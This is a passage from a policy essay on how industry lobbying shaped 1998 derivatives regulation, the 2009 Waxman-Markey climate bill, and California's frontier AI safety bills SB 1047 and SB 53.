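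Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC at the time, told Congress that such a company could get similar protection from futures, which are standard contracts traded on an exchange (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). The exchange's clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and bears the loss if either defaults. Companies negotiate over-the-counter derivatives privately, so they can choose amounts and dates that suit them, but each has to trust the other to pay.

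A default can also hurt people outside the contract. A bank that sells a swap usually offsets it with an opposite contract at another bank, so one failure may expose many others to losses they thought they had covered. Federal auditors warned of this in 1994, according to *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis. About 15 dealers did most of the business, and the auditors thought the sudden failure of one could endanger the whole financial system. Legislation to regulate the market failed after intense lobbying by the dealers and opposition from Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan.

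### The request for comment and the reaction

American law required futures to trade on regulated exchanges, but in 1993 the CFTC exempted swaps that sophisticated parties negotiated individually, while keeping its bans on fraud and manipulation. By mid-1997, the main types of swap and interest-rate option had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, two and a half times as much as at the end of 1994, and a market value of about $860 billion. Orange County, California, went bankrupt in 1994 after speculating in derivatives, and federal auditors later counted 360 substantial losses among customers. More than half of them raised concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts.

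The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) asked whether dealers should register, hold capital against losses, keep records and report to regulators. It also asked whether the agency should loosen its rules, for instance by allowing clearinghouses for swaps, and said the agency had no particular result in mind. The notice changed no rules. Any new restriction would have needed another round of comment and would have applied only to future contracts.

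The CFTC released the notice on May 7. That day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns". In June they asked Congress to stop the CFTC from restricting swaps while a group of officials studied the market.

Their main objection was legal, as Rubin's deputy, Summers, explained in July (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*). The CFTC could regulate swaps only if they counted as futures. But the law banned private futures based on company shares and many bonds, and the CFTC had no power to exempt them. If swaps were futures, a court might declare some existing swaps void, and whoever was losing money on them could refuse to pay. The SEC (1998) likewise told Congress that ordinary swaps were not futures, a view "shared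 overwhelmingly by the industry".

Born replied that the notice explicitly left the status of every contract unchanged, and that her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none. She added that in 1994 the same group of agencies had told Congress that the CFTC could revisit its exemptions. The legal problem was real, but Congress could have made existing contracts enforceable and still let the CFTC set conditions for new ones. Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt instead asked Congress to protect the contracts and restrict the CFTC in the same bill.

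Summers also argued that governments regulate such markets to protect small investors from fraud and to prevent price manipulation, and that neither danger was serious when large institutions traded swaps with one another. He agreed that officials should study whether derivatives could worsen a market crash, but he did not count this among the reasons to regulate, even though banks that can look after themselves may still take risks that endanger everyone else.

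### A near-failure, a moratorium and the 2000 act

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. It had less than $5 billion of capital and held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion. After Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August 1998, the fund lost most of its capital within weeks. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Deregulation Redux*, the fund had negotiated its derivatives privately, so others in the market did not know how large its positions were or how little collateral it had posted. On September 23, at the Federal Reserve's urging, 14 firms agreed to put $3.6 billion into the fund to prevent a sudden collapse.

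Greenspan told Congress that the fund's failure could have caused large losses at firms that had never dealt with it. The CFTC had asked in May about capital and reporting, which are directly relevant to that risk. But in October, a few weeks after the rescue, Congress passed the moratorium that Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt had requested.

The Farmington mine explosion had put mine safety on Congress's agenda, but the hedge fund's rescue cost taxpayers nothing, and few voters had reason to notice it. Greenspan even argued later that the episode had shown how a diverse financial system protects the wider economy from shocks.

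Born left the CFTC in 1999. That November, Summers, Greenspan and colleagues recommended that Congress exempt most of the market from the law on futures. Born's successor, William Rainer, also signed their report. Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000 as part of a large spending bill. The act removed most over-the-counter derivatives from CFTC and SEC oversight, though the SEC kept some powers against fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts illegal. By June 2008, the market's notional value had grown from $95 trillion to $673 trillion.

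### Who would have gained from a rule

Born warned Congress that losses on derivatives could reach ordinary Americans through their pension funds, mutual funds, insurers and local governments. The 2008 crisis spread further than that. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth and that more than 26 million people were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking.

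If a rule in 1998 had cut the chance of an $11 trillion loss by one percentage point, it would have been worth $110 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American household. Dealers' revenue from trading these derivatives was about $9 billion a year, and a rule would have cost them only part of it.

The households did not lobby, although a thousand dollars is more than ten times the average annual benefit of the ergonomics rule. Nobody could see the loss, because it had not happened yet and even experts could not have estimated its probability. Few people outside finance followed the subject, as is usual in quiet politics. A factory worker who would lose his job in 2009 had no reason in 1998 to connect his job with how much capital swap dealers held. Diversified shareholders had plenty to lose from a crash, but they faced the free-rider problem.

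The firms that managed savers' money took part in the debate as customers of the dealers. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a comment letter from the Investment Company Institute, the mutual fund trade association, described the institute's members as significant users of derivatives and urged great care before any change. Fund managers benefit from cheap, flexible swaps every year. Their clients might have gained more from a safer financial system, but had no association of their own.

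Futures exchanges had a commercial reason to favour regulation. They faced much stricter rules than the swap dealers they competed with, so they stood to gain if those rules applied to everyone. But looser rules for the exchanges could also remove their disadvantage, and the 2000 act loosened the exchanges' rules.

### Money, beliefs and borrowed expertise

Between 1999 and 2008, the financial sector spent $2.7 billion on reported federal lobbying, and people and political committees in the sector gave more than $1 billion in campaign contributions. The Commission concluded that the industry had played "a key role in weakening regulatory constraints". These totals cover every financial issue over a decade, so they are little help in explaining what happened to one proposal in 1998.

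Levitt told the Commission that whenever word of a proposed SEC rule got out, lobbyists complained to members of Congress, who then swamped the agency with letters and hearings. *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation, describes a call in which Summers reportedly told Born that 13 bankers in his office objected to her plans. Rubin testified after the crisis that he had agreed with Born but that the industry's opposition could not be overcome. His public statements in 1998 show no sign of agreement, and by the time he testified he had good reason to distance himself from them.

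Payments to politicians do not easily explain why three agencies objected on the first day, since their leaders were not running for office. Greenspan had opposed such regulation for years because he thought firms with their own money at stake would watch one another more closely than any official could. He kept that view after the hedge fund nearly failed. Yet he had said on the day of the joint statement that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was until something tested it, and that something eventually would.

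Regulators also feared losing the business to other countries. Notes of an April 1998 meeting, which the watchdog group POGO obtained, record a worry that the market "could flee to London" (*How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*). The evidence for this came largely from dealers. Summers told senators that talks with market participants suggested business was already moving abroad. He mentioned dealers who had stopped offering contracts to farming companies, corporations that had delayed deals in their own shares, and a software firm that had chosen Britain. Hawke, a colleague at the Treasury, gave a House committee the same three examples (*John D. Hawke, Jr., Treasury Under Secretary for Domestic Finance*). Neither man offered figures, and Born said nobody had given the CFTC any evidence.

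Congress, in turn, deferred to the agencies. InvestmentNews quotes Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, as saying that the three agencies had "more market expertise than the CFTC". Members of Congress relied on officials who relied on dealers, so a bank's claim could reach a congressional hearing without anyone checking it.

On this evidence, sincere belief and dependence on the industry's information explain the agencies' reaction better than money does, though money may have mattered more in Congress. Limits on campaign contributions would not have changed Greenspan's mind, but public data on dealers' positions might have let Congress check what he and the dealers told it.

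### What lenders that lobbied did with their loans

Economists have more systematic evidence about lobbying in the mortgage market, where the crisis began. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) combined lenders' federal lobbying reports with detailed data on their mortgages from 2000 to 2007. It counted lobbying specifically on mortgage lending and securitisation (packaging loans and selling them to investors).

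Lenders that lobbied more on these issues made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. Their lending grew faster, and so did the share of loans they sold on. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on payments in areas where these lenders had expanded fastest. The lenders' stock did unusually badly when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers got into trouble, and unusually well when the government announced a bailout. These lenders were also more likely to receive bailout money.

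Igan and colleagues conclude that politically active lenders contributed to the build-up of risk, but their results do not prove that lobbying caused the risky loans. A lender that had already decided to take more risk would have more to lose from strict rules, and so more reason to lobby against them. The late-payment figures also cover whole areas, so some of the borrowers who fell behind had loans from other lenders. Even if the risk-taking came first, the results suggest that the lenders whose loans most needed scrutiny lobbied legislators the most.

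Two of the three economists also studied votes in Congress between 1999 and 2006. *Making Friends* (Igan and Mishra 2011) reports that bills the financial industry considered unfavourable were far less likely to pass than bills to deregulate it. *Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (Igan and Mishra 2014) looks at legislators who changed their position over time, to account for those who always favour deregulation. Legislators were more likely to switch towards deregulation when the industry spent more on lobbying and when its lobbyists had connections to them, for example as former staff.

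They describe this as an association, since lobbyists choose whom to approach. A lobbyist who senses that a legislator is wavering will spend more time with them, and some of those legislators would have switched anyway. Baumgartner and colleagues found that lobbyists mostly work with allies, which makes this a serious possibility.

### How much derivatives contributed to the crisis

The Commission's majority called the 2000 act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis." It especially blamed credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a borrower defaults. The insurer AIG had sold such protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related securities. AIG did not have to hold reserves against these contracts, as it would have for ordinary insurance policies, and it could not meet its obligations when the housing market fell. The government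 committed more than $180 billion because it feared that AIG's collapse would bring down other institutions.

Six of the ten commissioners supported these conclusions, including Born, who was partly judging her own dispute. Three dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that derivatives unrelated to credit did not meaningfully cause the crisis. In *Dissenting Statement*, the fourth dissenter, Wallison, accused the majority of looking only for facts that fitted its assumptions about deregulation.

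In 1998, most of the derivatives market consisted of contracts on interest rates and currencies, and credit default swaps were a small part of it. This weakens the case that the CFTC could have prevented the 2008 financial crisis by acting then. Summers had listed credit derivatives among the contracts that might become illegal if they counted as futures, so the CFTC's authority over the type that later did the most damage was doubtful. It would probably have needed a new law to regulate AIG's contracts, but the 2000 act limited its authority instead.

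Hennessey and colleagues also asked how the financial industry's influence in Washington could explain bank failures in Britain, Germany, Iceland and other European countries, many of which had stricter rules. Some of those banks had bought American mortgage securities, but others failed because of bad bets at home. This is a good reason to doubt that American lobbying was the main cause. But European banks have lobbyists too, so the comparison is weaker evidence against financial lobbying in general.

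### The Dodd-Frank Act and what the industry regained

The crisis brought financial regulation the public attention it had lacked in 1998. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Gensler (2010), the CFTC's new head, said derivatives had played a central role in the crisis. President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. It required swap dealers to register, hold capital and report trades, and it sent standardised swaps through clearinghouses, all subjects Born had raised in her 1998 notice.

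The act left hundreds of details to the agencies, and the industry won concessions on some of them. In 2010, the CFTC proposed requiring firms to register as dealers if they dealt in more than $100 million of swaps a year. After objections from energy companies, banks and others, its final rule in 2012 set the threshold at $8 billion, eighty times as high. The Treasury also exempted most foreign-exchange swaps from clearing, as the act allowed. A higher threshold may have been sensible, since the failure of a very small dealer doesn't threaten the financial system.

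The industry also went back to Congress. Dodd-Frank had required banks to move some of their riskier swaps into separate companies without federal deposit insurance. Congress repealed most of that requirement in December 2014 through another spending bill. According to TIME, Citibank lobbyists reportedly drafted parts of the original version of the repeal, and the House Democrats who supported it tended to have received more money from financial companies.

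This was one of several attempts to weaken the Dodd-Frank Act, which the House voted to do five times from 2013 to 2015. *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2020) examined representatives who had voted for the act and later voted to weaken it. The Intercept's *How Much Does a Politician Cost* (2017) reports an earlier estimate from the same researchers, that each $100,000 from the financial sector raised a Democrat's odds of defecting by 13.9 percent. That would raise a 20 percent chance of defecting to about 22 percent. Donors may have given more to Democrats who already sympathised with them, so the true effect could be smaller.

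The industry has not regained the freedom from regulation it had in 2000. Clearinghouses now handle most interest-rate swaps, and dealers still have to register and report.

### The comparison with AI

A catastrophic-safety rule for AI would also guard against a rare loss that nearly everyone would share. It may also rely on a technical threshold, such as how much computing power brings a model under the law. Officials get much of their knowledge of advanced models from developers, who can warn, as swap dealers did, that strict rules will drive the work abroad.

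In 1998, however, no large firm asked for regulation, and the SEC could tell Congress that the industry overwhelmingly shared its view. The heads of several frontier AI developers have publicly called for some regulation. Officials who consult AI companies hear them contradict one another, which makes it harder to treat any one company's position as neutral expertise.

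## The 2009 American climate bill and the measured effect of lobbying

Companies disagreed just as openly over the climate bill that Congress considered in 2009 and 2010. General Electric and several large electric utilities supported it, while much of the coal and oil industry fought it. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all federal lobbying spending in those two years, according to the economist Kyle Meng in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Meng and fellow economist Ashwin Rode estimated how much the lobbying had changed the bill's chances, using lobbying records, share prices and bets people had placed on whether it would pass.

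### Free permits

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its two sponsors, proposed a cap-and-trade system. From 2012, the government would have capped greenhouse gas emissions from most of the economy, lowering the cap to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. Companies would have needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and could have traded permits with one another.

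Suppose a steelmaker emits a million tons a year and receives a million free permits. Each is worth $28, the price forecast for 2020 in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households From the Cap-and-Trade Provisions of H.R. 2454* (2009). If the steelmaker can cut 100,000 tons for $2 million, it can sell the spare permits for $2.8 million and keep $800,000. A steelmaker that had to buy its permits would make the same cut, because spending $2 million would save it $2.8 million. But it would end the year $28 million worse off than the one with free permits. Congress could therefore use free permits to soften opposition without allowing more pollution.

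As a candidate, Barack Obama had promised to sell every emissions permit, but the House bill would have given away 83 percent of them in 2020. The economist Robert Stavins calculated in Grist's *The wonderful politics of cap and trade* that private industry would keep only about a sixth of the permits between 2012 and 2050, although critics called the giveaway a gift to industry. Local electricity and gas companies would receive many of the other permits and have to pass the benefit on to their customers. Stavins considered the haggling over permits benign because it built support without raising emissions. He objected mainly to permits that companies could earn by producing more, which would subsidize production.

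Under the bill, manufacturers in industries with heavy foreign trade qualified for free permits if their industry's energy costs exceeded 5 percent of the value of its shipments. Meng (2016), in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*, compared companies just above and just below this threshold and estimated that free permits would have raised a company's value by 7 to 9 percentage points. Lobbying spending did not jump at the threshold, which suggests that companies had not set it.

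### The House vote and the Senate

The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that 44 Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it, so it would have failed if four supporters had switched sides. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to end debate. Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010, when a Republican won the election to replace the late Edward Kennedy. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had joined the negotiations, withdrew in April. Democratic leaders gave up on the bill in July without holding a vote.

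Lobbying is only one explanation for the bill's failure. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the Senate's 60-vote requirement, divisions among Democrats from different regions, and a Republican Party that Tea Party activists and wealthy donors had pushed to the right. She doubts that the recession caused the bill to fail, since Congress passed health reform during the same downturn. In *The Too Polite Revolution*, Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) add that environmental groups had bargained with large companies in Washington, built little support among ordinary voters and started their Senate campaign too late.

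### How share prices revealed each company's stake

To separate lobbying from these other causes, Meng and Rode had to know what each company stood to gain or lose. Lobbying reports do not include this information, and companies may misstate it in public.

From May 2009, traders on the betting site Intrade could buy and sell a contract that would pay out if a federal cap-and-trade law passed by the end of 2010. If the payout is scaled to $1, a price of 40 cents means that traders saw roughly a 40 percent chance of the law passing.

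Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion without the law and $9 billion with it. At a 40 percent chance of passage, investors should value it at $9.6 billion. If good news for the bill raises the chance to 50 percent, the value should drop about 1 percent, to $9.5 billion. An economist who sees the value fall 1 percent when the odds rise ten points can infer that the law would cost the company about 10 percent of its value. Share prices also move for many unrelated reasons, so Meng adjusts for movements in the whole market and combines many days of trading.

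Meng and Rode estimated how much listed companies that had lobbied on the bill stood to gain or lose from it, and compared these estimates with the companies' lobbying reports. Companies with more at stake spent more. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, names Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers. The biggest spenders included General Electric and the Californian utility PG&E, which expected to gain. Gabbatiss describes the two sides' spending as comparable, but EPIC, the Chicago energy institute where Rode worked, reports in *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* that the expected winners spent more.

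This seems to conflict with figures from Bartosiewicz and Miley, who report that electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying in the two years before Obama took office, compared with about $35 million for environmental groups. But those totals cover every subject the industries lobbied on, and some utilities wanted the bill to pass.

Share prices also indicate that investors, who had their own money at stake, did not expect the bill to cost as much as some of its opponents predicted. Four days before the House vote, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warned that the bill would reduce economic output by an average of $393 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office put the net cost in 2020 at $22 billion. Meng inferred from share prices that a permit would cost $5 to $19 in 2015, similar to forecasts from models funded by universities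 and governments. He could reach the higher forecasts of privately funded models only by making drastic assumptions.

### From spending to the chance of passage

Meng and Rode could not observe how the Senate debate would have gone with less lobbying, so they inferred lobbying's influence from spending, using a game-theoretic model in which companies try to influence a policy for their own benefit. If a law would cost a company $100 million, the company gains $1 million in expectation for each percentage point by which it lowers the chance of passage. If it spends $2 million on lobbying, it presumably expects to lower that chance by at least two points. Lobbying in this model changes the probability that a policy passes, whereas in Grossman and Helpman's model it determines the policy.

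The results implied that companies expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than companies expecting to gain. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* reports that the companies' lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 percent to 42 percent.

Earlier research estimated that the bill would have prevented $467 billion of climate damage worldwide, in 2018 dollars. Meng and Rode estimated the social cost of the lobbying at 13 percent of that, or about $60 billion. Their figure covers only climate damage and does not subtract what companies and households would have paid to cut emissions.

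Shareholders also had far more at stake than companies spent on lobbying. An earlier draft, Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion. A 13-point fall in its chances would then have been worth almost $20 billion to their shareholders, nearly 30 times what companies on both sides spent. The free-rider problem would produce a large gap like this, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different papers.

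Meng and Rode could not establish why the companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively. They told Gabbatiss that these companies might organise better, know more about the policy's consequences or have more influence through lobbying on related issues. Senate rules may be another reason, since opponents needed only 41 of the 100 senators to block the bill. Baumgartner and colleagues likewise found that defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage.

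### How far to trust the 13 points

Only 143 people traded the contract on the Intrade betting market, for a total of about $190,000, and its wording did not mention Waxman-Markey. If Intrade's odds moved only half as much as investors' real expectations, the method would make every company's stake look twice as large as it was. Meng tested for bias from thin trading and gave evidence that traders were responding mainly to Waxman-Markey.

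A company's stake also does not show what the company asked for. The study treats lobbying by expected losers as opposition, but some of them may have been willing to accept the bill in return for more free permits. The method needs a share price, so it cannot measure the stakes of privately owned companies, unions or environmental groups in the same way. Lobbying reports omit advertising and rallies, which Skocpol considers important to the bill's defeat.

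Even at face value, the estimate does not imply that lobbying was the main cause of the bill's failure. It puts the chance of failure at 45 percent without lobbying and 58 percent with it. If lobbying could only have hurt the bill, the chance that the failed bill would have passed without lobbying is 13 in 58, or a little over one in five.

Meng and Rode also used the model to find that giving more of the free permits to the companies that stood to lose would have weakened the opposition and improved the bill's chances. They acknowledged that this might be unpopular and have unintended political consequences. The unions were demanding free permits at the time for the industries that employed their members.

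### Polluting industries and their unions

The political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues that polluting industries keep their influence whichever party is in power. Business associations fight the cost of climate policy on the right, and industrial unions that fear job losses represent the same industries on the left. UC Santa Barbara's description of his book, *Carbon Captured*, calls this "double representation". In a summary for ISEP's *Carbon Captured* webinar, Mildenberger calls it the most important feature of climate policy conflict in advanced economies.

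Mildenberger thinks conflicts within countries explain weak climate policy better than the more common explanation, the free-rider problem between countries. Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) recounts his example of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed rich countries to emissions cuts. The Global Climate Coalition, a corporate lobby, spent $13 million on a campaign about the treaty's alleged costs. The United Mine Workers joined coal companies in opposing climate action. The AFL-CIO worried about competition from developing countries that would not have to cut emissions, so it promoted a Senate resolution against such a treaty. The Senate approved the resolution unanimously, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

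The AFL-CIO later changed its position. In 2009, it urged members of Congress to vote for Waxman-Markey, according to Talking Points Memo's *AFL-CIO Urges Congressmen To Pass Climate Bill*. *Organizations Supporting the Bill*, a list from Senator Markey's office, also includes the United Steelworkers, the United Auto Workers, the building trades and unions for service, communications and utility workers.

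Several of these unions belonged to the Blue Green Alliance, which the Steelworkers and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had formed in 2006. Its members had set out their terms in March 2009 in NRDC's *Labor Unions, Environmental Organizations Urge Passage of Climate Change Legislation in 2009*, asking for free permits for industries that use a lot of energy and charges on imports from countries without similar rules. The House bill included versions of both. In Geman's (2009) *Can push for climate bill forge a lasting labor-enviro alliance?*, an aide to a Pennsylvania congressman said the alliance had played "a significant role" in shaping them. The alliance also lobbied undecided House members, which may have mattered because the vote was so close.

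Foundations supplied about 60 percent of the alliance's budget of roughly $6 million, so union dues did not pay for most of the unions' lobbying alongside environmentalists. The unions' support remained conditional. In October, the trade magazine Concrete Products (2009) reported that the AFL-CIO's blog was citing a study's estimate that a badly drafted law would put at least 4 million jobs at risk. The study recommended rebates for American companies and tariffs on some imports.

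### The miners' bargain

The United Mine Workers did not endorse the House bill. Its president, Cecil Roberts, wrote in September 2009 that the union "cannot and will not support the legislation" unless the Senate improved it significantly. The union's lawyer, Trisko (2009), told senators in *Statement on behalf of the United Mine Workers of America, AFL-CIO* that climate legislation was the greatest threat to the union's members. Roberts's article is attached to that testimony.

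The union had reason to worry, because more than 30,000 coal miners had lost their jobs after a 1990 law on acid rain led power stations to switch fuels. In the main government forecast for Waxman-Markey, coal use in 2030 was 47 percent lower than without the bill.

Roberts wanted a weaker target for 2020, to give power companies time to install equipment that captures carbon dioxide and stores it underground. The House bill already included permits worth about $150 billion for companies that did this, and he asked for substantially more. In 2007, the union and the AFL-CIO had endorsed a climate bill that, by Trisko's account, set aside 8 percent of permits for this purpose, compared with about 4.6 percent in the House bill. Roberts also wanted companies to receive free permits based on their past emissions, so that nuclear and hydroelectric plants, which emit almost nothing, would not receive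 a windfall. All of these changes would have helped coal companies as well as miners.

The union did not simply try to kill the bill, because defeating it might not have preserved the existing rules. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Roberts told miners that either Congress or the agency would act, and that the agency's rules would destroy coal jobs faster. The threat of stricter agency rules also led some companies that would probably have opposed climate legislation to join environmental groups in negotiating over it.

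Mildenberger argues that governments design climate policies to accommodate polluters, and the bill's free permits for steel and money for coal, which unions helped to secure, fit that argument. But he cannot attribute the bill's failure in the Senate to joint opposition from polluters and organised labour, because most of the large unions wanted it to pass.

### Investors, miners and everyone else

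The bill threatened diversified investors far less than miners. The Congressional Budget Office expected losses on shares to be spread widely, because shareholders usually diversify, while unemployment would probably be concentrated in relatively few households and their communities. Meng estimated an average loss of about 2 percent of share value for the manufacturers in his sample. An investor with $100,000 spread across them would have lost about $2,000, and could have offset some of that by owning shares in companies that stood to gain.

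Investors with so little to lose had no strong reason to oppose the bill, and one might have expected a universal owner to support it. Senator Markey's office lists Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on environmental issues, among the supporters, but no index-fund manager or pension fund. It also lists venture capitalists, some of whom had invested in clean energy and so had a more direct interest. The list includes only public supporters, so large investors could still have lobbied quietly.

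Bartosiewicz and Miley found that most of the campaign's money came from a small group of wealthy hedge fund owners and foundations, mainly in California. These donors could not supply the local support that the campaign lacked. Tax law also limited lobbying by the environmental charities they funded and barred those charities from spending on elections.

Most of the bill's benefit would have gone to people who could not vote in American elections, because they lived abroad or had not been born. The $467 billion in avoided damage, divided equally among everyone alive in 2009, comes to about $70 each, or roughly $180 for an average American household. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost the average household $175 in 2020 alone, although households in the poorest fifth would gain about $40. American workers as a class might still have gained if climate damage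 proved worse than expected, or if the law had persuaded other countries to act.

A coal miner would have received the same $70 benefit as anyone else. But suppose the bill raised the miner's chance of losing their job by ten percentage points, and losing it would cost them $200,000 in future earnings. The expected loss would be $20,000, almost 300 times the benefit. A miner who accepted everything climate scientists said could still want the bill changed or stopped.

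Miners also had a union whose main purpose was to protect their jobs, but no union had the main purpose of protecting workers in general from a warmer climate. The AFL-CIO came closest, but it also represented the miners and steelworkers who might lose from the bill. A union's view of a safety rule may therefore depend more on whether its members work in the industry that has to change than on whether the rule benefits workers. The building trades could support Waxman-Markey in 2009 partly because new power plants would need builders, and data centres now give them a similar interest in the growth of AI.

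## Frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois

An ironworkers' council was the only union on an April 2024 list of supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required frontier developers to guard against catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted weaker laws, which mostly let developers write their own safety plans but require them to publish and follow them.

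### What SB 1047 required

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and costing more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

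Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have been $100 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages.

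CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reprints the official list of supporters and opponents from April 2024. The 41 supporters were mostly AI safety groups, small technology companies and investors. Many AI safety groups rely on philanthropic donors rather than members' dues. All nine opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology executives.

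Over the summer, the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA also urged the governor to sign the bill, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, backed it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Anthropic first opposed the bill and then gave it hedged support, writing that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that the company was not certain.

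California requires organisations to report their total lobbying spending each quarter and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The reports therefore cannot show how much either side spent lobbying on SB 1047.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, weakened it before the final votes. The April version would have barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, but the final version restricted only use and release. Wiener also dropped a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement for developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Anthropic had asked him in July to remove the agency and to limit penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm. Some changes made the bill stricter, including one that moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

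Another provision dropped from the bill would have required the largest developers and cloud-computing companies to publish their prices and charge all customers fairly. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the computing power that start-ups needed.

The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

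### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

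His first objection was an argument for covering more models, yet the law he signed a year later covered fewer companies. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and limited most duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The size threshold therefore seems unlikely to have been the decisive problem. The later law differed much more from the earlier bill in what it required of developers and in the fines they could face.

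Newsom was also under pressure from his own party. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to him that they were very concerned about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy", and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, criticised it publicly. The AI Now Institute attributes the veto to this pressure. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was thinking about the industry's future in the state. But he also followed through on his request for evidence by appointing a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

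### SB 53 and the switch to transparency

Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that report. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes it as narrower and focused on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine 100 times as large for a first violation involving a $1 billion model.

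SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits, ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and nine-member board to oversee the rules. Newsom's veto message had not criticised any of these provisions. The trade associations had opposed SB 1047 as a whole, and neither the message nor the Senate's analysis of SB 53 identifies who wanted each provision removed. Wiener may simply have dropped whatever he thought might provoke another veto.

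The new bill did add one important duty for large developers. They must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than any they have released.

Organised labour was more visible this time. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the service workers' union SEIU California joined the ironworkers in supporting the bill, although workplace AI bills remained a separate campaign. Unions had a familiar reason to support it, because it protected employees who report dangers. Eight business associations were officially listed as opponents. No frontier developer was listed on either side, but Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill in September 2025.

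The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that SB 53's safety protocols would burden start-ups. By the time the Assembly voted, the bill did not require companies below the $500 million revenue threshold to publish a safety framework. They only had to publish a basic report about each frontier model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and the Assembly passed the final one 45 to 7, according to the analysis prepared that night.

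### New York's late amendments

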